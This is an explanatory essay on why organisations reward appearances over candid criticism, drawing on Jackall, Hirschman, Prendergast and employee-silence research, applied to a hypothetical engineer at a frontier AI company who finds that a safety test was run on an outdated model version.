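# Why organisations reward appearances over candid internal criticism, and how this affects safety reporting in AI companies

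## What happens to a warning inside an organisation

In candid internal criticism, a member of an organisation frankly tells others inside it that something the organisation does or plans is wrong or unsafe. Researchers in management and psychology have found for decades that employees often keep such concerns to themselves and that some who speak up suffer for it, although many employers say they want to hear criticism. Part of the reason is that a frank warning, even a correct one, tends to spoil appearances, meaning whatever makes a person or an organisation look competent, loyal or safe to those who judge them. This matters for companies that build advanced AI because their staff are often the only people who can see a danger before it reaches the public.

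In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company is tidying up test results a week before a new model launches. One safety test measures how much the model helps someone trying to break into a computer network, and the model passed. She sees in the log file that her colleagues ran the test on a version saved in early March. The release version went through three more weeks of training, partly to make it better at writing code, so nobody has tested it for this danger. It may well pass too, but a new run would take four days and delay the launch. The marketing department has already announced the date, and the head of the launch has signed a document that lists the test as complete.

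Her employer is a frontier AI company. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff try to find out what harm a model could do and to keep the risk within limits. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) proposed a full version of this work, drawing on aviation and nuclear power. Staff would write step-by-step scenarios of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, attack the model themselves to find unforeseen dangers (red-teaming), and measure it before release against thresholds set in advance. They judged that the companies' published safety policies fell well short of this in early 2025.

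Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but before that they depend largely on what the company shows them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that most public information about developers' practices is what developers choose to disclose, and that employees or others add to it only in exceptional circumstances. Some companies let outside evaluators in before release, though Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wanted to know how long such evaluators get with a model, who pays them and what they may disclose. The engineer with the log file can discover the mistake in the March version, but an evaluator who received that version would have no obvious way to do so.

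### Five steps from noticing to the lesson colleagues draw

An employee's warning involves five steps: she notices a problem, she decides to speak, the message passes upward, the people in charge respond, and colleagues learn from that response. Near and Miceli (1985) also treated whistleblowing as a sequence in *Organizational Dissidence*. They thought that research on the subject lacked a sound theory, and proposed a model in which a member who believes she has evidence of wrongdoing decides what to do and the organisation's authorities then react.

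The mismatch was easy to miss because it was a string of digits in a file that perhaps six people had opened. One of them may have seen it and assumed that three weeks of extra training made no difference. To notice the problem, the engineer needed access to the file and enough knowledge to doubt that assumption.

Then she has to decide whether to say anything. Hesitation is common. Milliken and Morrison, in *Sounds of Silence*, reported that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had been in situations where they felt unable to raise a concern at work. They name both fear of the consequences and a belief that speaking would change nothing as reasons. MBA students are not representative of the workforce, and the figure includes anyone who had felt this way at some point, so it is better evidence that the experience is familiar than of how many warnings organisations lose.

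Suppose she tells her manager, he tells the head of testing, and the head of testing mentions it to the head of the launch at the end of a meeting about something else. Each of them rewords the warning a little. "We tested the wrong model" can turn into "there's a versioning question that the team is looking at" without anybody lying. The person with the authority to delay the launch hears only the second version.

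She could order a new run, or ask someone competent to compare the two versions and conclude, perhaps rightly, that the old result still holds. She could also thank the engineer warmly and change nothing, or ask why an engineer was going through old log files in launch week.

Two other engineers saw the original message in the team's chat. Within a month they will know whether anyone repeated the test and whether their colleague has a place on the next launch. When one of them finds a problem of his own, he will remember what happened to the first warning. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, describes research that treats speaking up as something employees do repeatedly, where the circumstances of one attempt influence whether they make another. Knoll (2021), in the review *Silence in Organizations*,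 lists among the field's main findings that silence is contagious. The open questions he lists include whether some people are more susceptible than others and how people break a spiral of silence once it has started.

A warning has to get through the first four steps to do any good, and the losses multiply. Suppose staff notice four-fifths of problems and speak about four-fifths of those, four-fifths of their messages arrive intact, and managers act properly on four-fifths of what arrives. The company then deals with about 41 per cent of its problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although no single step looks alarming. These numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, which they are not. An engineer who expects a bad response is less likely to speak, so better responses from managers should also make staff more likely to report problems.

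Warnings that nobody raised are also hard to study, because they usually leave no emails or minutes behind, and researchers mostly learn about them by asking people afterwards. Executives who receive no complaints likewise can't tell from that alone whether the product is sound or the staff have stopped talking.

### Voice, silence, retaliation and whistleblowing

Voice means raising a problem with people who have the power to act on it, instead of leaving or keeping quiet. Management researchers often use the word more broadly. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) also applies it to suggestions and work-related opinions that an employee volunteers to someone higher up. An engineer who proposes a neater way to store test results is exercising voice in this broader sense, but she risks much less than an engineer who says that a signed document is wrong.

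Silence here means knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it. This is close to a 2001 definition by Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, which Knoll adopts. The colleague who opened the log and understood nothing was not silent, because he had no concern to withhold. Someone who says "looks good to me" at the launch meeting while privately doubting the result is silent, despite having spoken. So is someone who complains only to a friend at lunch, if the friend has no power over the launch. Knoll would also count people who hold back out of habits they have never examined, but the word "knowingly" excludes them. Silence is not always harmful, and Knoll points out that professionals work efficiently partly by not saying what everyone in the room already knows.

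Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern. It ranges from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. The reason for the harm can be hard to establish. If the engineer gets a bad review in June, she may believe it was because she raised a concern, while her manager may believe it was because she missed a deadline in May.

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. Researchers generally use the word for both internal and external reports, though many people use it only for leaks to journalists or complaints to a regulator. *The Sound of Silence*, a review from Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, quotes Near and Miceli's definition, which it treats as the most frequently used: the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" by current or former members of an organisation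 to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. A report to the company's own board fits this definition, so much whistleblowing is also voice.

Under that narrower definition, the engineer's first message probably isn't whistleblowing, because somebody made an honest mistake about versions. That changes if the head of the launch learns of the mistake and leaves the test marked as complete. A definition that includes danger as well as wrongdoing covers the message before then, which seems right for a technology that could do harm without anyone breaking a rule. The law often covers less. Bommasani and colleagues describe whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing, and note that protection tends to depend on the topic and the route the person used. Whether the engineer's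 message would qualify depends on her employer's policy and on where she works.

### Leaving, complaining and staying loyal

She could also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how firms and other organisations that are getting worse find out and recover. He described two routes, exit, in which customers stop buying or members quit and the loss alerts management, and voice, in which they stay and complain. He was most interested in how the two interfere with each other.

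Exit carries little information. If the engineer resigns, her managers do not learn from it which test ran on which version. Exit can also remove the people who would have complained. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the roads first, leaving the railway with those least inclined to complain. Because public money covered the railway's losses, these departures hardly troubled its managers, and competition did not bring the improvement that economists would usually expect.

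The same thing can happen to a safety team. The person most concerned about a botched test is the most likely to resign over it, and her departure leaves the team less worried on average, even though nobody still there has changed their mind. Research on employees offers some support for this, though neither of the two findings here directly tests Hirschman's argument. Knoll reports from a collection of case studies that easy opportunities to change employers contribute to silence, and SIOP cites work suggesting that people who lack confidence in their voice may end up leaving.

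Organisations should not make leaving difficult, because a complaint has more force when the person making it might quit if nothing happens. Managers can safely ignore someone who has nowhere else to go. Hirschman thought that voice needs exit to be possible but not too easy. Loyalty helps because a loyal member stays longer than a purely calculating one would, hoping to put things right, which gives voice a chance to work. But an engineer who is fond of her colleagues may spend the extra months withholding criticism that would embarrass them.

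Hirschman's original theory treated voice as a burden that a sensible person keeps to a minimum. He later qualified this, writing that the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 had reminded him that using one's voice can at times be deeply fulfilling in itself. If people strictly weighed what they personally stood to lose and gain, we would expect very few warnings. Hirschman's correction helps explain why people do give them, sometimes at great personal sacrifice.

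### Who gains from a warning and who pays for it

The company stands to gain from what the engineer found, so it may seem odd that anyone would punish her. Suppose the release version has a one in ten chance of failing the test, and shipping a model that fails would cost the company $50 million. Finding out first is then worth about $5 million on average. If a four-day delay costs $1 million, the warning leaves the company $4 million better off, ignoring the cost of repairs.

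The head of the launch has different incentives. Nine times in ten the new run passes, and she has missed a public date over what looks in hindsight like nothing. The tenth time it fails, and she has to explain why she signed. She sees very little of the $4 million either way. If she lets the launch go ahead, she will most likely never hear about the matter again, and if something does go wrong, it may be many months later, with the blame spread over everyone who signed. She also has a say in the engineer's next assignment. The warning benefits the company and its customers, but it embarrasses one or two people who have power over the critic's career. The sociologist Robert Jackall documented this kind of dependence among American corporate managers.

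Keeping quiet can be reasonable for an engineer. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) write in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that silence can undermine an organisation's decisions and its ability to correct errors, but may still make sense to an employee who expects her manager to react badly and then make her job harder.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The head of the launch may sincerely come to think that the engineer has poor judgement about priorities. She is also right that most warnings of this kind are false alarms (nine in ten, on the figures above), and that a company whose managers stopped for every doubt would never release anything. Somebody has to weigh the warnings and reject some of them. Outsiders, and often the engineer too, find it hard to tell whether a manager rejected a warning after considering it or simply wanted it to go away.

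Managers have good reason to listen to warnings if they are sure to be blamed for a disaster, and some of the proposals for AI companies try to create that accountability. Campos and colleagues want each major risk to have an owner, a named person responsible for managing it, with oversight from the board and an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure. Unlike the head of the launch, a risk owner has a personal stake in hearing that a test went wrong. But if the risk owner's superiors judge the work mainly by whether launches happen on time, the risk owner will have much the same reasons as the head of the launch to wish that nobody had opened the log file.

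## How careers come to depend on appearances

When the head of the launch wants a promotion, whether she gets it will depend on what her superiors think of her work. In the 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall spent many months among American corporate managers to learn how they win their superiors' approval and how the effort affects them. Management scholars still cite his book, *Moral Mazes* (1988).

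Jackall looked for what he called moral rules-in-use, the rules managers follow at work whatever they believe at home or say in public. A former vice-president of a large firm told him that doing right in a corporation means doing what the man above you wants.

### Three companies and thirty-six refusals

Jackall recalled in *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009) that he did most of his fieldwork in a large textile company, a large public relations firm and a large chemical company that belonged to a conglomerate. He concentrated on upper-middle managers, who have bosses above them and many people below them. He also wrote detailed case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organisations, some of them companies and some government bodies. Another 36 corporations refused him full access, though he collected some material from them too.

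The companies that turned Jackall down mostly told him that the study would bring them no tangible benefit, or that the timing was bad because of some "transition". A few sympathetic managers advised him to drop the words "ethics" and "values" and write about decision-making and trade-offs. He rewrote the proposal that way, and some managers then dismissed it as reinventing the wheel. An academic ethicist who had offered to help objected that the bland version hid what Jackall was really doing. The ethicist used the franker version to put him in touch with a senior executive, who felt uncomfortable suggesting to his colleagues that an outsider examine their ethics.

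Jackall finally got in through luck that had little to do with the merits of the proposal. He later concluded from the refusals that managers had been judging whether they could feel comfortable with him, which is also how they judge each other.

### How a manager gets ahead

Impressions matter so much partly because it is hard to say who caused a result. Jackall's *Moral Mazes* describes a process that failed at a cost of about $50 million. The researchers, who had made part of it work on an experimental scale, said the engineers had implemented the research badly. The engineers said the research was ill-conceived. A superior choosing which of them to promote can't run the project again with different engineers, so he relies on his impressions of them. Jackall told Hervé Laroche (2006), who interviewed him for the *European Management Journal*, that big corporations have no system for tracking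 credit and blame, and that both go to whoever happens to be in the right or wrong place at the time.

According to *Moral Mazes*, a manager responsible for profit and loss will not survive if he regularly misses his targets. But he will rise if he misses them only sometimes and has the expected social skills, whereas a manager who lacks those skills will not rise even if he always meets his targets.

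The main skill is making other people comfortable. Managers are expected to be calm, cheerful and predictable, and to keep strong convictions to themselves. Jackall's managers could damage a colleague by calling him brilliant, because it usually meant that he had shown off his intelligence and made others feel threatened. They also marked people down for "always asking why" and for not knowing when to back off. One of them admitted that a man who argues before doing as he is told is most annoying when he turns out to be right, since a man who is wrong can at least be patronised. Being right about a safety concern therefore does not protect the person who raises it, and may count further against her.

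A manager also needs a patron, who may be his boss or someone several levels higher. Jackall called this arrangement a patrimonial bureaucracy, meaning a formal hierarchy that runs on personal loyalty. A manager who accepts targets from his boss takes on a personal obligation to him, and similar obligations run up to the chief executive. *The Impact of Structure and Corporate Ideology*, a later reassessment of Jackall's book, highlights what happened when a man Jackall calls Smith became president of the chemical company. Smith had risen through marketing in a small division, and he promoted his former colleagues, friends and allies from there. Powerful managers elsewhere took demotions, early retirement or a "special assignment" in a distant office where they could look for another job. Subordinates who watched this concluded that their futures depended on whom they knew.

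In these relationships, bosses leave the details to subordinates and take credit for the results. A boss who gives exact instructions shares the blame if they fail, so many bosses state an objective and leave the method to someone else. One manager explained that if he told a man exactly what to do, he would lose the right to shout at him afterwards. Being vague also lets the boss avoid what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge". In an example from *Moral Mazes*, a boss asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then tells him he can do better. The boss repeats this until the subordinate works out the solution the boss wanted from the start, without the boss learning what it will take to carry it out. Jackall found that subordinates who want to get ahead let the boss take the credit if the solution works.

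Finally, successful managers move on quickly. In *Moral Mazes*, a company lawyer told Jackall that he could negotiate a contract containing a phrase that would do the company great harm under certain conditions. Most likely nobody would ever find out. If those conditions arose after he had changed jobs, the trouble would be his successor's. The lawyer thought that people in high positions had never stayed anywhere long enough for their problems to catch up with them. Some managers thought this was what being on the fast track really meant.

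A candid warning interferes with nearly all of this. When the engineer from the previous section reports that her colleagues tested the wrong version of the model, she makes the head of the launch uncomfortable and tells her something she could otherwise have avoided knowing. The engineer also ties the mistake to a particular date and a person who is still in the job, whereas a year later someone else might have been running launches.

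### Why other managers thought Brady was a fool

Jackall describes a health professional, whom he calls White, who found that many workers in a company's textile mills were losing their hearing. White collected data and wrote a report. Because of his training and religious background, he saw the hearing loss as a plain moral issue and presented it as one. He had no supporters higher up, his recommendations threatened powerful interests, and his moral tone made other managers uneasy. He made no progress and eventually left the company.

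In a more extreme case, an accountant named Brady found discrepancies in his company's financial operations and discussed them with a close friend, a fixer with no defined job and excellent access to the people at the top. Brady wrote an anonymous memorandum, which the friend took to a meeting of senior figures. Immediately after the meeting, the company fired the friend, and armed guards escorted him out of the building. Brady then understood that the chief executive was falsifying the books. He took all his evidence to the company's chief lawyer, who refused to deal with it. When Brady's boss returned from Europe, the company fired Brady too and threw him out of the building with his belongings. The chief executive later retired, handed his post to a loyal lieutenant and accepted an honorary position as head of internal audit.

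Jackall asked what other managers made of this. They saw no moral dilemma in it. In their view Brady had failed at something practical, because he had broken rules that everyone in a bureaucracy ought to know:

1. You never go around your boss.
2. You tell him what he wants to hear, even if he says he wants dissent.
3. If he wants something dropped, you drop it.
4. You anticipate his wishes, so that he never has to behave like a boss.
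5. If he does not want something reported, you cover it up. You do your job and keep quiet.

The managers in *Moral Mazes* also thought Brady had good excuses for doing nothing. Other people plainly knew about the accounts and had let the matter be, so the managers saw no reason for him to make himself the vulnerable one. They regarded manipulating inventory values, misdating invoices and putting money aside for a convenient moment as part of running a large corporation.

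Finally, they complained that Brady had brought a private moral code to work, where it had no place. They believed that people in an organisation settle the truth between themselves, and they did not see compromising over it as a defeat. They did not want evangelists working for them, and said they too would have got rid of Brady.

This is better evidence of what managers think sensible than of what they do. They risked nothing by saying in an interview that they would fire an imaginary subordinate, and some of these men may have enjoyed sounding hard. Still, they treated the second rule as common knowledge. This matters because if experienced staff assume that a boss who asks for dissent doesn't mean it, even a sincere boss will have trouble getting any.

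### Prendergast's yes men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) explains how an employer who wants to know the truth can still end up with staff who echo their supervisors. Brady's chief executive, by contrast, had a crime to hide. Prendergast traces the problem to the way firms reward effort. A firm wants its workers to look into things carefully, which is tiring, so it offers more pay for better work. Often it has no objective measure of quality and has to rely on the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor judges a report partly by whether it matches his own opinion, the worker has a reason to shade the report towards that opinion. An honest attempt to make people try harder can therefore create pressure to conform, even if nobody is vain or corrupt.

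A much simplified example with made-up numbers shows how strong the pressure to agree with a boss can be. A worker has inspected a product and thinks it 70 per cent likely to have a fault. From what he knows of his boss's views, he thinks it 80 per cent likely that the boss will find no fault. The worker gets a bonus of 10 if his report agrees with the boss's finding and nothing if it doesn't. Reporting a fault is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him on average, and reporting no fault is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. His own opinion of the product doesn't affect either figure, so he would gain just as much by conforming if he were certain of the fault.

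Now suppose the truth sometimes comes out before the firm pays the bonus. With probability *q*, the firm judges who was right by the actual state of the product. Otherwise, it relies on the boss's opinion, as before.

| What the worker reports | Expected bonus if the boss's opinion settles it | Expected bonus if the truth settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault (his honest view) | 2 | 7 |
| No fault (the boss's likely view) | 8 | 3 |

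If *q* is the probability that the truth decides the matter, honesty is worth 7*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 5*q*, to this worker, and conformity is worth 3*q* + 8(1 − *q*), or 8 − 5*q*. He gains by saying what he thinks only when *q* is above 0.6.

The threshold depends on how sure he is. If he were certain of the fault, honesty would be in his interest once *q* passed 0.375. If he thought the fault only 55 per cent likely, *q* would have to exceed about 0.86. This is a problem because warnings that come early enough to be useful tend to be uncertain.

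Slow harms keep *q* low because the firm pays the bonus long before the damage appears. White's mill workers, for example, lost their hearing too slowly to affect anyone's annual review. Rare harms have a similar effect. Suppose a faulty product causes a visible accident in only 5 per cent of years, and the boss's opinion stands whenever there is no accident. The worker thinks a fault is 70 per cent likely, so he sees a 3.5 per cent chance that the truth will come out this year. That raises the value of honesty from 2 to about 2.3 and leaves conformity at about 7.7. A year without an accident will also look to everyone like proof that the boss was right.

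Rewarding people for being right would not always help, even if the truth came out every time. In the engineer's case, the new model had a one-in-ten chance of failing its safety test. Someone paid for correct predictions would do best to say that the model is fine, and would collect nine times out of ten. The risk deserved a warning because of how bad a failure would be, but a bonus for accuracy doesn't depend on that. A new run would reveal the truth in four days, but the head of the launch decides whether to order one and may prefer not to know.

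Prendergast showed that a firm worried about yes men may be better off giving up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, which presumably means accepting that some of them will put less effort into gathering information. The desire to conform also makes firms more likely to centralise decisions, because consulting people further down is less useful if their reports mostly repeat what the boss already thinks.

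Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disputed how hard the choice is in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They argued that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes men result from badly designed pay, and companies can reward effort without creating them. Such a contract would probably not have helped much at the companies Jackall studied.

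Managers there cared most about promotion and a patron's goodwill, neither of which is set out in a contract. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled a situation closer to theirs, in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and compete for a prize. They found that competition can turn employees into yes men who agree too readily with preconceived ideas. Paying employees under individual contracts, instead of ranking them against each other, eased the problem.

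These mathematical models show that sensible people could behave like this under certain assumptions, but not how often real employees do. They also assume that the worker knows what he is hiding. In Bénabou's *Groupthink*, people instead avoid or reinterpret bad news because dreading the future is unpleasant in itself. In his model, this denial spreads from person to person when it harms others, and limits itself when it benefits them. A manager in such a group has no concern to withhold, because he has convinced himself that nothing is wrong. Deliberate concealment and sincere denial could easily occur in the same office, and they would look much alike from outside.

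### How far the account applies today

Jackall studied a handful of American companies some forty years ago, and almost all their managers were men. It is harder to judge how typical these companies were because 36 others refused him access. Those that refused may have had more to hide, or those that let him in may have been unusually careless about their reputations. His 18 whistleblowers are also a skewed group, since an accountant whose boss promptly corrects a discrepancy he reports is unlikely to be included. Surveys are therefore a better guide to how often critics lose their jobs.

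Much of the evidence about who gets promoted also comes from managers' own explanations, and managers who were passed over have a reason to blame politics. But Jackall heard similar explanations, such as the lawyer's remarks about outrunning mistakes, from managers who had done well and had less reason to criticise the system.

In the interview with Laroche, Jackall acknowledged some gaps in his research. He had done no extensive fieldwork in newer, decentralised companies, and he said it was an open question whether personal ties matter as much there. From conversations with people who worked in such companies, he suspected these ties might matter even more. He also said there was little data on women managers in large industrial corporations, though he had seen no difference in the women he observed in public relations, publishing and advertising.

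*Moral Mazes Redux* makes a bolder claim. It finds the same "organized irresponsibility" in the 2008 financial crisis, the closing of American factories, the regulators who missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, and the careers of university presidents and big-city mayors. The account fits the bankers fairly well, since they earned their bonuses years before the losses arrived. But the essay is not based on new fieldwork, and listing so many different failures is not enough to show that they share one explanation.

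Later scholars have mostly kept Jackall's account but softened it. Henriques reviewed the anniversary edition of *Moral Mazes* and judged it still valuable for the sociology of organisations. *The Impact of Structure and Corporate Ideology* argues that Jackall's findings still matter because large bureaucracies survive in modified forms, though it calls his picture rather bleak. It holds that hierarchy and the pursuit of shareholder value influence how managers behave but don't determine it, so a manager may still weigh his situation and act differently. Like Henriques's review, it rereads the book and adds no new observations of managers at work. It traces part of the short-termism Jackall saw to investors who wanted quick returns and to the threat of takeover. A company free of those pressures might treat its critics better.

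The economist Walter Block argued in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that markets would take care of the problem, because firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas governments face little or no such discipline. Hirschman's Nigerian railway, which public money kept going despite its bad service, is the kind of case he had in mind. The argument works best when the firm itself soon bears the losses from its mistakes. It works less well for hearing loss in a textile mill, where the workers bore much of the harm, or for any danger that may take years to show up. Jackall also found his yes men in private companies, which evidently stayed in business despite relying on them.

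Some people expect companies run by their founders to be different, and founders still run several frontier AI companies, including Meta. A founder who controls the company has no boss to please and no need to move on before his mistakes surface. He can push through a project that career managers would have avoided, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he turned Facebook towards the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds. If they are right, what the founder believes is a better guide to how such a company will handle a danger than how its middle managers get promoted. Jackall's account may not apply to small start-ups either, because everyone can see who did what. Start-ups tend to lose this advantage as they grow and add layers of managers.

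This is a good argument about the decisions a founder makes himself, but he bases them on information from other people. The typical employee of a large founder-led company still has a boss, who also has a boss, and they all have careers to protect. A founder with strong and well-known opinions could even make conformity more attractive, because his staff hardly have to guess what he thinks. If the worker in the earlier example were 95 per cent sure that his boss would find no fault, instead of 80 per cent, conforming would be worth 9.5 and honesty 0.5. His bonus would then have to depend on the truth about 69 per cent of the time, up from 60, before reporting the fault became the better choice.

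## Why employees keep quiet

Suppose the engineer who found the mistake in the safety test sits down to decide whether to report it. She gains something if the report leads to a new run, and she loses something if her superiors make her pay for it. Neither is certain, so she has to weigh each by how likely it is. On these terms she should speak if

*p* × *V* > *r* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that her report changes something, *V* is what that change is worth to her, *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is what retaliation would cost her.

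She cares a good deal about the test, so on an arbitrary scale she values a new run at 100 and avoiding retaliation at 80. She thinks her report has a 5 per cent chance of changing anything and a 10 per cent chance of bringing retaliation.

| Situation | Average gain from speaking | Average loss from speaking | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first estimate | 5% × 100 = 5 | 10% × 80 = 8 | Silence |
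| Half the risk of retaliation | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5% × 80 = 4 | Speak |
| Twice the chance of changing something | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 80 = 8 | Speak |

She keeps quiet at first, although she would accept the damage to her career if speaking up were certain to lead to a new run. Either of the two changes is enough to reverse her decision. Silence can therefore come from the belief that speaking up will change nothing, as well as from fear of punishment.

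Preventing retaliation may therefore not be enough to get employees to speak up. If the engineer thought her report had a 1 per cent chance of changing anything, she would speak up only if the risk of retaliation were below 1.25 per cent. If she thought it had no chance, she would have no reason to spend an afternoon writing it, even if she were fully protected from retaliation.

In practice the two chances are probably linked, because a manager who takes reports seriously is less likely to punish the people who make them. The sum also leaves out Hirschman's observation that speaking up can be fulfilling in itself. In the first row of the table, fulfilment worth more than 3 would make speaking up the better choice. Another omission is the embarrassment of reporting one's own mistake, which an employee has to face even if nobody punishes her. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard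 Business School, pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that errors bring up feelings of shame, which people would rather avoid.

### What forty employees said about it

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large city university. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them, the 85 per cent mentioned earlier, remembered at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so at least a third of the group had held something back despite being generally comfortable.

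Most gave more than one reason. These were their main fears and beliefs:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Interviewees who gave it |
|---|---|
| Getting a bad name, for example as a troublemaker | 12 (30%) |
| Damaging a relationship | 11 (27.5%) |
| Futility | 10 (25%) |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 (22.5%) |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 8 (20%) |

Each reason was given by only one more person than the next, so the order means very little. It is more interesting that people mentioned the futility of speaking up about as often as the fear of losing a job or a promotion, and that many of their other worries were social.

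Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin offered an explanation, which they called speculative, of why employees take the risk of being seen as a troublemaker so seriously. In their account, once people see an employee that way, they hear even ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. They trust the employee less and leave them out of conversations. The employee then struggles to get the help their job requires, and their work and career suffer.

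A bad name for raising problems also makes it less likely that anyone will act on an employee's next warning. Someone who expects to find something worse next year therefore has a reason to keep quiet now and save her credibility. One interviewee talked about being careful which battles to fight. This caution is sensible for each person, but if everyone at a company does the same, managers will hear about very few problems while they are still small.

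Fifteen interviewees had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, the most common subject. Fourteen had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, and eight about ethics or fairness. The engineer's discovery fits more than one of these groups, because she can hardly report that the test ran on the wrong model without implying that someone ran it badly.

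Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin likened the decision whether to speak up to a calculation of expected gains and losses, but warned that this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. The *r* in the engineer's sum is the risk she perceives, which may be much higher than the actual risk.

The interviewees were few, fairly young and relying on memory. They may also have wanted to look good, though the researchers thought this would have led MBA students to understate how often they kept quiet, since they like to see themselves as people who speak up.

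Thirteen interviewees put their silence down partly to their own inexperience or low position. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries, and found that people who feel powerless are more likely to keep quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. The effect was weaker when supervisors were open. The experiment helps because a survey alone can't easily show whether powerlessness causes silence or years of silence make people feel powerless. Broader social differences may matter less. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison found no difference in withholding by gender, education or income among 439 full-time employees, according to a summary of *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*.

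### Unspoken rules about speaking to bosses

People seldom do sums before a meeting. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argued that much silence comes from beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted and rarely examine. They identified five:

- The boss feels that current practices are his own, and will take criticism of them personally.
- You need solid evidence or a solution before you raise a problem.
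- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

Jackall's managers would have recognised the third, since it was the first of the rules that Brady broke. The second is a particular problem for safety reports, which are most useful before anyone has solid evidence. The engineer knows that nobody tested the release version, but she can't show that it is dangerous until somebody tests it.

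Detert and Edmondson drew these beliefs from interviews at a large high-technology company. Edmondson put the number of interviewees at more than 230 in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, while the website Business Psychology gives 190. Staff at every level had held back suggestions for improvement as well as bad news. The withheld suggestions surprised Edmondson more, because a helpful suggestion seems to carry little risk. In three further studies, she and Detert surveyed people elsewhere to check that they held the same beliefs, and found that the beliefs helped predict silence even after allowing for other known influences.

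Employees can hold on to a belief like this after the boss who taught it has gone. Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn such beliefs from parents, teachers and sports coaches long before they have a job. An employee who learned early that people in charge dislike criticism may then say nothing to a manager who would welcome it. How much a manager can do to hear more depends largely on whether the present workplace can change these beliefs, and the studies disagree about this.

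For *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal. Members of the same team tended to hold similar beliefs about speaking up, and about 23 per cent of the variation lay between teams. This suggests that people learn at least some of these beliefs at work. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) studied employees of four organisations, found no such clustering, and concluded that the workplace has very little effect on these beliefs. He also tried to change them in an experiment by priming people to feel angry or afraid, but they stayed much the same.

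Knoll and colleagues studied more teams but surveyed everyone only once, so they could not track changes in beliefs. They acknowledged that members of a team might think alike because their leader had picked similar people, or because those who thought differently had left.

They also asked about silence from fear and silence from resignation, the feeling that nothing will change anyway. Teams with a more open manager had less of both, but the link was stronger for resignation (a coefficient of −0.75) than for fear (−0.49). If the manager's openness is the cause, it seems to work more by persuading people that speaking up is worthwhile than by making them feel safe. The climate of the whole organisation had only a weak link with resignation (−0.19) and no clear link with fear, so a general campaign for candour may do little if managers stay as they are.

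### Psychological safety and the hospital errors

An employee's own team can also make it easier to speak up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting an error or raising a problem, without being punished or humiliated. Such a team isn't necessarily close or friendly. Members of a close team may be less willing to disagree because they don't want to spoil the mood.

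Edmondson studied 51 teams in one manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did these things performed better. She had reasoned that people will reveal an error if they believe the team won't reject them for it and can make good use of the information. These conditions resemble the absence of fear and the absence of futility. But once she accounted for psychological safety, confidence in the team's abilities had no separate link with these behaviours.

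Those results don't necessarily conflict with the Portuguese survey, where the manager's openness was more strongly linked to resignation than to fear, because the two studies measured different things. A team can be confident of its own abilities and still have a manager who ignores what it says.

Edmondson's *Are Great Teams Less Productive* recounts her earlier study of drug errors in hospitals, published in 1996. Well-led teams appeared to make more mistakes than the others because they reported more of them. A nurse in one team told her that mistakes with such toxic drugs are serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" People in that second team expected blame and tended to keep what they knew to themselves.

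Suppose one team in a hospital makes 100 errors in a year and reports a fifth of them, while another makes 60 and reports half. The hospital receives 20 reports from the first team and 30 from the second. If it judges them by the number of reports, it will criticise the second team, which made 40 fewer errors. That team can easily improve its record next year by reporting fewer errors.

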